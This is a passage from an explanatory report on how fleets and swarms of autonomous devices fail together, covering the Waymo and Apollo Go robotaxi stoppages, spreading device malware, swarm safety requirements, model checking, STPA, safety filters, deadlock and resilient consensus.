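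The police's preliminary finding was "system failure", and they said they were still investigating. A recorded message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause, and Apollo Go's customer service gave local media a similar explanation, EVMagz reports. Neither Baidu nor the authorities seem to have published a detailed account since.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought the cars had more likely lost communication with Baidu's central system than had a fault in their driving software. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary published 100 days after the failure, the cars lost contact with the cloud and followed a "minimal-risk" rule that made them stop where they were. That account is plausible but unofficial, and it doesn't explain why only about a tenth of the fleet stopped. The other cars may have been parked or connected to a different server,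 or the fault may have affected only part of the mobile network.

If the account is right, the rule was reasonable for a single car on a quiet road, where stopping is often safer than driving on unsupervised. On an elevated highway, it left passengers among moving traffic. With 100 cars, it also blocked much of the road network and overwhelmed customer service. One passenger said he called more than 20 times before anyone answered, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The same report, from 3 August, says service had returned to three districts after about four months. In the meantime, China had reportedly stopped issuing new permits for such cars (Alvarez, *China suspends robotaxi permits after Baidu Apollo Go outage in Wuhan*, 2026).

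### Ordinary faults or interaction

A sceptic would say that neither event has much to do with collective behaviour. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of automated vehicles, called San Francisco's trouble an "operational management failure", according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. On this view, Waymo was like an understaffed call centre on a busy day. The cars all followed the same cautious rule, without organising themselves or adopting a plan, and the company had not prepared for so many requests at once.

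The sceptic is probably right about Wuhan, because a shared fault is enough to explain why the fleet halted. If a car stops when it loses its cloud connection, it would stop even if the other 99 cars weren't there. The interaction came afterwards, when the stopped cars forced other drivers to brake or swerve.

The same test gives a different result for San Francisco. A single Waymo car at a dark signal would have requested confirmation, received a quick answer and driven on. Whether a car got stuck depended on how many others were requesting confirmation at the same time. Waymo's account supports this. The company says its cars had no notable problems with dark signals in the first hours of the outage, and that delays began when requests surged.

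City records only partly fit that account. Dispatchers began calling the hotline at about 3 pm, two hours before the reported surge, and a Waymo car had blocked firefighters at the substation even earlier. The head of the city's emergency department told the supervisors that problems had begun almost immediately. The queue therefore can't explain every blockage, although it remains the best explanation for those in the evening.

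Stopped Waymo cars may also have caused other Waymos to stop, though the evidence for this is weaker. A quarter of the 42 incidents involved several driverless cars, and a resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his home. Several cars can get stuck at one junction because each is waiting for a helper, or because the first is blocking the rest. The time and place of each stop would help distinguish these explanations. If stops caused further stops, new stops would be most likely near earlier ones and within a few minutes of them, even after allowing for how many cars were passing. Waymo reports these details to the state regulator but claims they are confidential, and the city has asked for access.

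The San Francisco blockage therefore began as a shared fault, which interaction made much larger. It fits De Wolf and Holvoet's description of emergence about as well as their example of a traffic jam does, but explaining the recorded events doesn't require self-organisation or a group goal.

Many cars can also get stuck at the same time when none of them has a fault. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stood in heavy traffic near San Francisco's Presidio park, and some ran out of power and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. The jam was the shared cause, and a car that runs out of power in a jam prolongs it for the cars behind, which drains their batteries further.

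### Faults that spread

In both stoppages, the cause reached many cars directly. A fault can also start in one device and spread to others. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in robots and vehicles that use AI, describes how a local fault or attack can travel through the remote updates, cloud services and shared training data that connect a fleet, and cause physical harm.

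An update is the fastest way for a whole fleet to fail, since one faulty file can reach every car. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines and hospitals. Devices usually check an update's digital signature before installing it, which blocks files that weren't signed with the maker's key. This doesn't protect against a mistake by the maker or an attacker who has stolen the key.

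Releasing an update to a few cars first limits the damage only if the fault shows up quickly. Waymo's confirmation rule could have passed every stage of a staged release, because it caused no serious trouble until many cars encountered dark traffic signals on the same evening.

A fault that passes directly between devices spreads more like an infection. Its growth depends on

R = k × s,

where k is the number of other devices that an infected one reaches before someone repairs it, and s is the share of those devices with the same weakness. Suppose a delivery robot reaches 1.5 others on average and all of them run the same software. Then R is 1.5, and after ten rounds one infected robot has led to about 58 new infections in the latest round alone, as long as there are still enough healthy robots to infect. If only half the robots have the weakness, R is 0.75, and the outbreak ends after four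 robots on average, including the first.

Real devices have already spread malicious software in this way. In 2016, the Mirai program infected hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and video recorders. Each infected device searched the internet for others that still had a factory password. The attackers then used the devices to flood websites with traffic.

Malware can spread between devices by radio, without an internet connection. In 2016, researchers took over Philips Hue smart lamps in an office building from a drone several hundred metres away. They calculated that an infection could jump from lamp to lamp across a city if there were enough of them, but they did not release one. In 2025, security researchers published a Bluetooth flaw in several walking robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. They said that an infected robot could find and infect others within range.

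These cases show that connected devices can infect one another and that attackers can take control of robots. There seems to be no public case of a fault that spread from car to car in traffic and changed how the cars drove. Cars from one maker often communicate only with the maker's servers, as Waymo's do when they request confirmation. For now, a bad update or a failed service is therefore a more realistic danger to a fleet than an infection between neighbouring cars.

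### Whether different software would help

An operator could run two or more independently written programs in its fleet, so that an error in one doesn't stop the cars running another. Suppose each program has a 1% chance per year of an error that stops every car using it. If all 1,000 cars run the same program, there is a 1% chance that they all stop. If two programs run on 500 cars each and their errors are independent, there is about a 2% chance that half the fleet stops and only a 0.01% chance that the whole fleet does.

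The average number of stopped cars is ten a year in both cases. Using different software therefore replaces a rare total failure with partial failures that are twice as common. This helps if a city can cope with 500 stopped cars but not 1,000, and hurts if 500 already block the main roads. The gain is larger for infections, because halving the share of vulnerable devices can push R below 1 and stop an outbreak.

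The assumption of independent errors is doubtful. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs that students at two American universities had written separately from one specification. Across a million test cases, the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent, partly because the same inputs were difficult for everyone. Two robotaxi programs would probably handle the same rare situations badly. If they also used the same training data or map, their errors would overlap even more.

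Running different programs also doesn't prevent failures in a part they share. If Waymo's fleet had run two programs that both asked the same helpers about dark signals, the queue would have been just as long. If half of the 800 cars in the example crossed dark signals without asking, the rest would send 1,200 requests an hour, which is about as many as the helpers could handle. But that is a poor reason to mix the two behaviours, because cars should cross without asking only if it is safe, and in that case all of them should.

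Variety can also create new conflicts, as it seems to have done between the simulated cars that Hammond and colleagues trained on different national rules. When devices compete for a charger or a lane, differences between them help in some conditions and hurt in others.

With a second program, an operator would have two programs to develop, test and repair, and neither would learn from all the fleet's driving. The operator would also have less evidence that each program is safe, and this loss is easier to quantify than the added expense. Suppose a fleet running one program has driven 100 million miles without a particular kind of accident. A standard statistical rule then gives 95% confidence that the accident happens less than once in 33 million miles. If two programs had driven 50 million miles each, the limit for each would be once in 17 million. An attacker who wants to cause some disruption,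 rather than stop the whole fleet, would also have two programs to search for a weakness.

Duplicating a service is usually cheaper than duplicating the driving software. An operator can connect its cars to two mobile networks, run its servers at separate sites, or train extra helpers for emergencies. Cyprus Mail reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the American road safety regulator, told Reuters that operators should have to provide backup remote operations for a catastrophic failure. A city with several robotaxi companies gets some variety without planning for it, though their cars may still depend on one mobile network and will encounter the same traffic light outages.

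An operator needs to know which shared part failed before it can choose what to duplicate. A second mobile network would have kept the Apollo Go cars moving if the first had failed, but not if the fault was in Baidu's own servers. Until the cause is published, other companies can't tell which backup would have helped.

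## Specifying and testing a collective before deployment

Testing one robotaxi could not have revealed the queue for Waymo's helpers, and engineers specifying a single car would have had no reason to mention it. To test a fleet for such a failure, engineers must first specify what the whole fleet has to do. For example, they might require that no more than 1% of the cars on the road ever wait over two minutes for a helper, even when every traffic light in a district is out.

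### A requirement for the group

Suppose that robots run the cloakroom of a concert hall. In plain words, guests should get their coats quickly, and the robots should never crowd any part of the room. An engineer could turn this into a measurable condition:

*With 20 to 50 robots, of which up to five have broken down, at least 95% of the coats requested in any ten-minute period reach the counter within four minutes, and no square of two by two metres ever contains more than four robots.*

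Each half of this requirement is easy to meet alone. Robots that stay parked far apart never crowd the room but deliver no coats, and robots that deliver fast enough may still jam the aisles. The ten-minute period matters because a 95% target for the whole evening would allow 100 of 2,000 coats to be late, and those might all belong to the last 100 guests.

*AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives about 25 example requirements for a cloakroom run by a robot swarm, a group of robots that act on local information without a central controller. One requirement is that fewer than five robots request help from a trained worker at a time, which would limit the kind of queue that formed in San Francisco. Another is that fewer than 10% of the robots be stationary outside the delivery area at any time, where "stationary" means not having moved for more than ten seconds.

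The effect of a percentage limit like this depends on the size of the group. The rule permits four stationary robots in a swarm of 50 but none in a swarm of five, because one robot is already 20% of the smaller swarm. The list also contains a looser limit of "less than 20%", but it still permits no stationary robots in a swarm of five.

A precise numerical requirement can also be impossible to check. One example requires that hard collisions increase by less than 0.1% when a tenth of the robots lose communication. A swarm without faults must have less than one such collision a day. To detect a 0.1% increase reliably, engineers would need to count roughly 16 million collisions with the fault and as many without it.

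### From requirements to a safety case

AERoS is a process for showing that the emergent behaviour of a swarm is safe. Abeywickrama and colleagues adapted it from AMLAS, a method from the University of York for assuring machine-learning components. AERoS has six stages, and engineers return to an earlier stage when a later one exposes a problem.

| Stage | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Known hazards, and descriptions of the site, the robots and the intended group behaviour | Safety requirements that apply to the swarm |
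| 2. Requirements | The output of stage 1 | Measurable limits, checked by expert review and simulation |
| 3. Data | The measurable limits | Rules on what each robot may sense and store, test environments, and measures of success |
| 4. Behaviour | The limits, data rules and test environments | A program for the individual robots, with a record of design decisions and test results |
| 5. Verification | The limits, the program and a set of test scenarios | A log of which limits the swarm meets |
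| 6. Deployment | The verified program and the descriptions from stage 1 | Results from real robots, and a log of expected differences between the tests and everyday use |

At the end of each stage, engineers also fill in a template for one of the six parts of the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. For the cloakroom, the top claim might be that the swarm can safely serve a concert. One claim below it would be that robots never block the fire exit, and simulations and trials would support that claim. A reader who doubts the top claim can trace it to the evidence it depends on.

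The process doesn't set the limits or decide how much evidence is enough. Abeywickrama and colleagues had one safety engineer review their requirements. They checked all the requirements in a simulator except the one that people carry devices that report their position to the robots. The simulator copied a laboratory of four by four metres, although the imagined cloakroom serves events with 50 to 10,000 guests. The paper has no complete worked example, so there is no evidence yet that swarms developed this way have fewer accidents.

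### Five robots and a fire exit

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, later applied some of these requirements to five real robots, each 25 centimetres wide, in an arena of 3.7 by 3.7 metres. A robot wandered at random until it found one of three carriers, then lifted it and kept wandering until it reached a delivery area along one wall.

The researchers marked a red zone in front of a fire exit, which no robot may enter, and an amber zone around it, which may hold at most one robot. They tested the fire-exit rule in a simple simulation, in a detailed one that included friction and collisions, and with the real robots. They also built formal models from the simulation data and used the program PRISM to check about 55 properties of them. These included the probability that a robot enters the red zone and whether robots spend more time on their work than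 on avoiding one another.

| | Simple simulation | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials of 200 seconds | 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| Time with a robot in the red zone | 14 s | 46 s | 73 s |
| Time with one robot in the amber zone | Not given | 31 s | 80 s |
| Time with several robots in the amber zone | Not given | 11 s | 44 s |

The 14 seconds come from the formal model of the simple simulation, in which a robot was in the red zone during 14 of the 200 one-second steps. Every method showed that the swarm broke the rule, but the results differed on how badly. On the real floor, several robots gathered near the exit for four times as long as in the detailed simulation, even though both ran the same code. Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute such differences to the robots' random movement and to small inaccuracies that build up during a trial. With so few trials, chance may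 also explain part of the gap.

The agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because the robots' program contained no rule about the red zone. The zone covers about 11% of the floor, so if five robots were spread at random, at least one would be inside it 46% of the time, or for 91 of the 200 seconds. Any reasonable method should detect violations this frequent. A harder test would be a swarm that breaks the rule once in 1,000 evenings.

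The formal models also provide little independent evidence, because they contain averages from the simulations and can't show a behaviour that never occurred in the simulations. They did help the researchers notice that the simulated robots spent more time avoiding one another than working, which could lead to a livelock, where robots keep moving but get nothing done. The simple simulation also broke the 10% rule on stationary robots, but nobody checked that rule on the real robots.

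The measurements had gaps too. The cameras sometimes lost sight of a robot, once for almost 23 seconds. The researchers also reduced the recordings to one position per second, which is too infrequent to check a rule that applies "at any time", because a robot at its top speed of two metres per second could cross the narrow side of the red zone in less than half a second.

### Checking every state of a model

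PRISM is a probabilistic model checker. Like the model checker that searched smart homes for conflicts, it explores the states a system can reach. The engineer also gives the probability of each move, so PRISM can calculate how likely the system is to reach a forbidden state. It covers every possible sequence of moves in the model, unlike a simulation.

Suppose that a robot on the open floor has a 10% chance at each step of entering the amber zone. From there it has a 10% chance of entering the red zone and a 70% chance of going back, and otherwise it stays. Let a(t) be the chance of reaching the red zone within t steps from the open floor, and b(t) the chance from the amber zone. Both start at 0, and

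a(t+1) = 0.9a(t) + 0.1b(t),

b(t+1) = 0.1 + 0.7a(t) + 0.2b(t).

After ten steps, a is 9.6%. If five such robots moved independently, the chance that at least one of them reached the red zone would be about 39%. But robots get in one another's way, so the model has to cover their joint states. Ten components with five modes each have

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

joint states. If engineers could test one of these per second, they would need 113 days, and would still have tested only single states rather than the sequences that lead to them. A model checker can often handle ten million states, but twenty such components have about 95 trillion.

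If the components are identical, counting how many are in each mode is enough. Abeywickrama and colleagues did this for their robots. For ten components, counting reduces 9.8 million states to 1,001. But the method does not record where each robot is, and it does not work for ten devices from ten makers.

Continuous quantities make verification harder. Schupp and colleagues modelled robots that synchronise their flashes, and verifying their first versions took longer than the two-minute limit at seven or eight robots. After several improvements, they could prove in under four minutes that 280 robots would synchronise, but only from one exact set of starting times. When they let each starting time vary by 1% of the flashing cycle, the program could verify two robots within its one-minute limit, but not three.

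Model checking is good at finding rare sequences of events that a random simulation would probably miss, and it can print the steps that lead to a violation. It can't find failures caused by something the engineer left out of the model, such as a slippery floor.

### Promises with conditions

One way to avoid a huge joint model is to check each part separately and then check that the parts fit together. In an assume-guarantee contract, a component guarantees a behaviour provided that its surroundings meet stated conditions. For example:

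- Each robot guarantees that it will not hit another, provided that position reports arrive within 0.2 seconds.
- The radio guarantees delivery within 0.2 seconds, provided that no more than 20 robots use it.
- The concert hall guarantees that no more than 20 robots are on the floor.

The engineer checks that somebody guarantees each condition. If somebody adds a 21st robot to the hall, the check fails, even though the robots and the radio are unchanged. In the house with the locked door, the same check would have shown that no function guaranteed power to the motion sensor, if somebody had listed power as a condition.

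Contracts that depend on one another may fail to prevent the behaviour they were meant to rule out. Suppose robot A's contract requires it to stay below 0.5 metres per second as long as robot B does, and B's contract requires the same with respect to A. Both could travel at full speed without breaking their contracts, since neither's condition holds. The engineer can fix this by requiring each robot to start below the limit and to stay below it at every step if the other was below it up to the step before. Neither robot can then be the first to exceed the limit, so both stay below it.

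Checking parts separately can also raise false alarms. In the model of Schupp and colleagues, two robots that start half a cycle apart stay half a cycle apart until the first flash. Analyzing the robots separately loses this connection, so the analysis includes combinations of states that can't occur. Schupp and colleagues recovered this information by adding a common clock to each part.

Learned components pose a different problem because engineers can usually support these components' guarantees only with statistics. If each of ten components keeps its guarantee in 99.9% of hours, all ten keep theirs in at least 99% of hours, however their failures are related. For 1,000 components, the same calculation gives a minimum of 0%.

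Hardware conditions are easy to specify but hard to meet. In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) adapted a published collision check to small drones and recorded 140 outdoor flights, including six by a swarm of eight. Each drone repeatedly calculated the space it might reach in the next four seconds and sent the result to the others. The original Python code was too slow, and the radios were too unreliable for a central computer to do the work. In the final version, a check took about half a second, most of it spent broadcasting.

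Few researchers would discover such problems, because few fly their swarms outdoors. Phillips and colleagues examined 330 papers on controlling or verifying groups of robots and found that 8% included an outdoor experiment and 1% included one with more than three drones.

### Hazards without a broken part

Model checking and contracts both start from a list of things that must not happen. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) helps engineers write that list. Leveson's *STPA Handbook* explains that STPA covers accidents caused by unsafe interactions between working components, as well as those caused by failures.

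The analysts first decide which losses to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process and what information comes back. For every control action in the diagram, they ask how it could cause harm, then look for the circumstances that could lead to this. *Applying systems-theoretic process analysis in the context of cooperative driving* (2019) lists the four ways a control action can be unsafe. The table applies them to a helper's confirmation that a robotaxi may cross a dark junction.

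| How the action can be unsafe | At the junction |
|---|---|
| It is missing | The car waits and blocks the road |
| It is present in the wrong situation | The car drives into crossing traffic |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The car has blocked an ambulance by the time the answer arrives |
| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The car uses an old confirmation after the traffic has changed |

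An analyst could have written the third row before Waymo had any cars on the road. The analyst would naturally ask next what could make the answer late, and would likely think of many cars asking at once. But STPA gives no probabilities, so the analyst would still need the queue calculation to learn how many requests are too many. The result also depends on the diagram, so the analysis will probably miss the connection between a sensor and its power socket if nobody draws it.

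Evidence that STPA works better than older methods is modest. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared it with fault tree analysis, which traces an accident back to its causes, and failure modes and effects analysis, which traces the effects of each part's possible failures. In the experiment, 21 students applied the methods to train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system. STPA led to more distinct software safety requirements but took these beginners longer. The experiment counted requirements, and a longer list may not prevent more accidents.

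Ordinary STPA considers one control action at a time. Kopeikin (2024) extended it to unsafe combinations of actions by several controllers, such as two that both act when only one should, or two that each leave a task to the other. In a case study of crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together, the extended method found causes that an earlier hazard analysis had missed. Ten controllers with one action each give 40 cases when actions are considered singly and 720 when they are considered in pairs, so Kopeikin developed an algorithm to group the cases.

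*Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026) applies another extension to a Norwegian course where operators control up to three drones. Some operators could not tell a colleague's order from a suggestion, and others missed alerts because there were too many. The researchers had watched the training sessions before completing the analysis, so their study doesn't show that the method would have predicted these problems. They also warn that skills from the simulator may not carry over to live flights, where the time pressure and stress are real.

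### What 3,000 clean runs establish

Simulation runs can show that a requirement fails, but they can't prove that it always holds. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. If none of the runs fails, the 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, roughly 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
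|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

So even if the five robots had kept clear of the fire exit in all five physical trials, they might still block it in almost half of future trials. After 3,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is still about one in 1,000. At that rate, a company running such swarms in 500 halls every evening would have one failure every two evenings on average.

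These bounds apply only to the conditions in the runs. If every simulated floor is dry, 3,000 runs provide no evidence about wet ones. An error in the simulator also affects every run. Group size is another condition. The chargers that shared a meter settled down in a group of three but produced growing swings in a group of five, so a test with three would have been misleading.

Sifakis wants a failure rate of one per 100 million hours for safety-critical tasks. To demonstrate that rate by testing, engineers would need about 300 million hours without a failure. A maker of devices that work alone can collect those hours quickly by running many at once. Testing group behaviour takes much longer, because 1,000 robots working together for an hour provide only one hour of evidence about the group.

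Sifakis argues that an AI system that passes the hardest tests may still fail easier ones, so engineers can't rely on the common time-saving shortcut of testing only the hardest cases. In simulations he cites, automated driving software that had handled a difficult scene sometimes failed in an easier version, for example one with fewer vehicles. He adds that learned systems have no equivalent of the rules for judging whether tests have covered the important parts of traditional software. A computer search for failures often finds them faster than random runs do, but engineers can't infer a failure rate from a search that finds none.

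### Changes after release

All this evidence concerns the software that engineers tested. A device that learns after release gradually behaves less like the version they tested, even if every change improves its own performance. For example, if three of the chargers that each corrected half the gap learn to correct 80% of it, which works better for a charger alone, their combined correction rises from 1.5 to 2.4 times the gap. Swings that used to die down then grow by 40% every minute.

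AERoS leaves out robots that learn individually. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes how engineers used model checking to verify a domestic robot's decision-making, and lists changing home environments as an open problem. The safest arrangement is to let devices collect data but not change their own behaviour. The operator can then train a new version, test it in a group and install it as an ordinary update.

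Updating devices one at a time creates groups that run a mixture of old and new versions. Ten identical robots can form 11 mixtures, including all old and all new, so testing each mixture with 3,000 runs takes 33,000 runs. If the ten devices differ from one another and each may have its old or new version, there are 1,024 combinations, which take about three million runs. Updating every device at once avoids the mixtures, but a faulty update then reaches the whole group.

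With contracts, a new version can replace an old one without fresh tests of every combination if it keeps all the old guarantees and needs no new conditions. This helps only if the contract covers everything the other devices depend on. For example, a robot that now passes on the left instead of the right may still satisfy a contract that covers only speed and distance.

Devices from unknown makers are the hardest case, because engineers can't test with a product that doesn't exist yet. Sifakis points out that devices will join and leave a group, move around and take on new roles. He recommends ruling out dangerous situations in the design because they are hard to analyse afterwards. Engineers can at least test with deliberately difficult robots, such as one that never gives way, one that misreports its position and one that stops in a doorway. A failure in these tests reveals a real weakness,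 but passing them doesn't show that the system will work safely with every unfamiliar device.

A designer can also assume very little about unknown robots, but the robots then need more space. Suppose each robot takes up to a second to stop. Two robots of the same make, both limited to 0.5 metres per second, need at most a metre between them when they approach head-on. If an unknown robot might approach at two metres per second, the gap has to be 2.5 metres. A crowded cloakroom may not have room for that, so the hall would have to admit fewer robots or require every maker to respect a common speed limit. If it set a limit, it would also need a way to detect during the evening when a robot breaks it.

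## Keeping a running collective within limits

A concert hall could enforce its robots' speed limit in several ways. Each robot could run a small program that caps its own speed, the robots could check one another, or a monitor could watch the whole floor and slow down any robot that exceeds the limit. Engineers use all of these methods, but each guarantees the limit only under assumptions that may not hold on a busy floor.

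### A slow model above a fast controller

Language models are too slow to brake or steer, but they can still choose goals. In their survey of language models in control loops, Du and Chan recommend a two-layer design. The language model runs every few seconds or minutes and sets a target, a limit or a controller's settings. A fast, verified controller runs many times a second, using the latest values until new ones arrive. The 100 test cars on Interstate 24 had a similar division, though their slow layer was not a language model.

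In this design, control engineers can treat many of a language model's faults as problems they already know. A slow answer is a delay. A failed call is a lost message, after which the controller keeps its old settings. A wrong but plausible answer is a disturbance, like a gust of wind that pushes a drone off course. The model's setting θ is then

θ = θ* + δ,

where θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the error. If the controller responds smoothly to its settings, the error changes its commands by at most L|δ|, where L measures how sensitive the controller is.

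Du and Chan derive a design template for stability from this. If the controller with ideal settings would stay near its target despite small disturbances, and large errors by the language model are rare enough, then the combined system also stays near its target. How near depends on the size of the errors and the time between calls. Du and Chan call this a design template rather than a theorem because engineers still have to prove that its conditions hold for their own system.

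Suppose a controller closes half the gap between a cable's load and its target every minute. A language model sets the target, which should be 28 kilowatts. If its value is off by up to 2 kilowatts, the load ends up within 2 kilowatts of 28. If the model writes 280 instead, the load still ends up within the model's error of 28, but that error is now 252 kilowatts, so the bound is useless. Ordinary code therefore has to reject any target above the cable's limit before it reaches the controller.

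A group can fail the template's conditions even if each device meets them. The five chargers that each corrected half the gap were unstable even with a perfect target, so the template would not apply to them. Errors can also add up. If eight chargers each have their own model, with an error of about 1 kilowatt, the total is typically off by about 3 kilowatts when the errors are independent, but by 8 when they all go in the same direction. Chargers that run the same model on the same prompt may well err in the same direction.

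Frequent changes of settings are another danger. Suppose that two batteries are x and y kilowatts away from their targets, and a language model chooses between two settings:

- Setting A changes x to 2y and y to 0.
- Setting B changes y to 2x and x to 0.

Either setting brings both batteries to their targets within two steps if the model leaves it in place. But if the model alternates between the two settings, a deviation of 1 kilowatt in the second battery becomes 2 in the first, then 4 in the second, then 8 in the first. Du and Chan say researchers have mostly not analysed the stability of such switches.

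The survey also found that guarantees weaken as the language model becomes more directly involved in the fast control loop. They are strongest when the model is used offline to write a program that engineers verify before installing, and weakest when it issues actions directly. One team tried direct control in a greenhouse with live plants, where the climate changes slowly enough for a slow controller. The survey found that work on groups of machines used language models the most and analyzed stability the least, and that almost none of it certified how the whole group behaves.

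### Safety filters

A safety filter checks a command just before the device carries it out and changes it only if it would be unsafe. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, describe a common type, based on a control barrier function. For two robots, this function is

h = d² − D²,

where d is the distance between them and D is the minimum distance. It is positive while they are far enough apart and 0 at the limit. The filter requires that

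dh/dt ≥ −γh,

where γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. In words, the safety margin h may shrink, but ever more slowly as it approaches 0, so it never becomes negative. Among the commands that satisfy this condition, the filter picks the one closest to the planned command.

Suppose two robots drive straight towards each other at 0.5 metres per second, with D at 1 metre and γ at 1 per second. The condition limits how fast the gap may close, and each robot gets half of that allowance. Neither may drive faster than

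v = γ(d² − D²)/(4d).

| Distance between the robots | Highest speed towards each other |
|---|---|
| 5 m | 1.2 m/s |
| 3 m | 0.67 m/s |
| 2 m | 0.38 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.21 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 0.05 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 |

The robots keep their planned speed until they are 2.4 metres apart, and then the filter slows them down. Five seconds later they are 1.02 metres apart and almost still.

This guarantee depends on both robots running the filter. If one has no filter and keeps driving at 0.5 metres per second, the other's half of the braking is not enough. The robot with the filter backs away only once they are less than 1 metre apart, and it matches the other's speed only when they are 0.41 metres apart. To allow for robots from unknown makers, an engineer has to make each robot responsible for the whole condition and leave it room to retreat.

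The calculation also assumes that robots can change speed instantly. A robot travelling at 0.5 metres per second that slows by 0.5 metres per second every second needs 25 centimetres to stop, so two robots heading towards each other need half a metre beyond the minimum distance. Rostomyan, Savla and Ioannou (2026), in *A Coupled Control Barrier Function Approach to Deadlock-Free Multi-Robot Conflict Resolution*, let their controller break the barrier condition at a penalty. They found that limited braking causes some violations however high the penalty is, so they enlarged the safety margin. They tested their controller only in simulation.

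*Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems* (2016) describes a method that accounts for each robot's acceleration limit and changes the group's planned commands as little as possible. This version needs a central computer because it computes all the commands together.

Filters have worked on real robots. *The Robotarium* (2016) describes a testbed where researchers can remotely run their own programs on a group of small robots. Those programs may contain mistakes, so every command passes through a filter. In one experiment, ten robots swapped positions with the filter on.

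### Safe and unable to move

The two robots that met head-on are now in deadlock. Each still has a command to drive forward, but the filter reduces it to zero. They are safe but will never reach their destinations. Grover and colleagues prove that two robots always deadlock if they and their destinations lie on one line and each has to pass the other. Making one robot more aggressive does not help.

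Two real robots rarely line up exactly enough to deadlock, because sensor noise pushes them off the line. Grover and colleagues therefore had to stage the two-robot deadlock in their hardware test. But three of their robots got stuck without staging and stayed stuck until a person intervened. The number of ways to get stuck also grows quickly with the size of the group, from one arrangement for two robots to four for three and 18 for four. For ten robots, the researchers' formula gives a lower bound of about two million.

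A small random push can free the robots, but the filter that trapped them may trap them again. Grover and colleagues instead have each robot check whether it has almost stopped far from its destination. If so, the robots circle each other at exactly the minimum distance until they have swapped places, then drive on. The researchers prove that two robots using this method reach their destinations without getting stuck again, and tested it on two and three real robots. The robots need enough free space to turn, which a narrow aisle may not have.

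Preventing a deadlock is often easier than resolving one. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) proposes changing speeds just enough for one robot to pass first. Suppose two robots, each half a metre long, are 2 metres from the same doorway and driving towards it at 0.5 metres per second. If one slows to 0.4 metres per second, it reaches the doorway after five seconds, just as the other has passed through.

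The robots still need a rule for who slows down, because if two robots slow down equally, the tie between them remains. Rostomyan and colleagues let the designer set a number for how strongly each robot yields to each of the others, and derive conditions on these numbers that rule out deadlock.

A filter also prevents only the harm that engineers have written into h. A filter for distances would not have kept the five laboratory robots away from the fire exit, and guests would still wait just as long for their coats if a filter kept the exit clear. Nor can a filter correct bad measurements. If a robot's estimate of its own position is a metre off, the filter may allow a collision while every number it checks looks safe.

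### Discarding the extremes

Devices can reduce measurement errors by comparing their readings, but with plain averaging, one stuck sensor can pull the whole group to any value. Resilient consensus limits this influence. In the most common version, engineers choose a number F of faulty neighbours that each device should tolerate. At every step, a device discards the F largest received values above its own and the F smallest below it. If there are fewer than F values on one side, it discards all the values on that side. It then averages the remaining values with its own.

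Suppose a device holds 21, its neighbours send 20, 21, 22 and 90, and F is 1. The device discards 90 and 20 and averages 21, 21 and 22, which gives about 21.3. A plain average of all five values would be 34.8. If the faulty neighbour had sent 22 instead of 90, the result would still be 21.3, so the more extreme value has no extra effect on the average.

The device never has to work out which neighbour is faulty, but it throws away good readings, such as the 20 in this example. The healthy devices also now agree on some value between their lowest and highest starting values, rather than on the exact average.

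Even this weaker guarantee requires a well-connected network. In the earlier line of four sensors that read 20, 22, 24 and 30, no sensor has more than two neighbours. With F at 1, each sensor discards every value it receives, so its own value never changes. This prevents the jammed sensor at the end from skewing the others' values, but it also prevents the others from reaching agreement.

*A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) notes that having many links is not enough to guarantee agreement. Suppose there are two groups of ten sensors, and each sensor is linked to every other sensor in its own group and to one in the other group. One group measures 20 and the other 30. Each sensor receives only one value that differs from its own and discards it as possibly faulty. The two groups therefore never agree, even though all 20 sensors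 work.

A network is r-robust if, for any two groups of devices with no member in common, at least one group contains a device with r or more neighbours outside that group. According to *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017), the healthy devices reach agreement if the network is (2F + 1)-robust and each of them has at most F faulty neighbours. Tolerating one faulty neighbour per healthy device therefore requires a 3-robust network. The smallest such network has five devices, with at most one of the ten possible links missing.

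As devices move, their network changes, so someone would have to keep rechecking the condition. *Distributed Resilience-Aware Control in Multi-Robot Networks* (2025) describes a related check as hard to build into robots because there are so many combinations. With only 20 devices, there are about 1.7 billion pairs of groups.

Devices need fewer links at any one moment if they also use recent values. *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024) describes a method in which devices keep everything received within a set time, so that links from different moments count together. Yuan and Ishii (2022), in *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication*, show that devices also need fewer direct links if they pass on messages from devices further away. With both methods, some of the values are older by the time devices use them.

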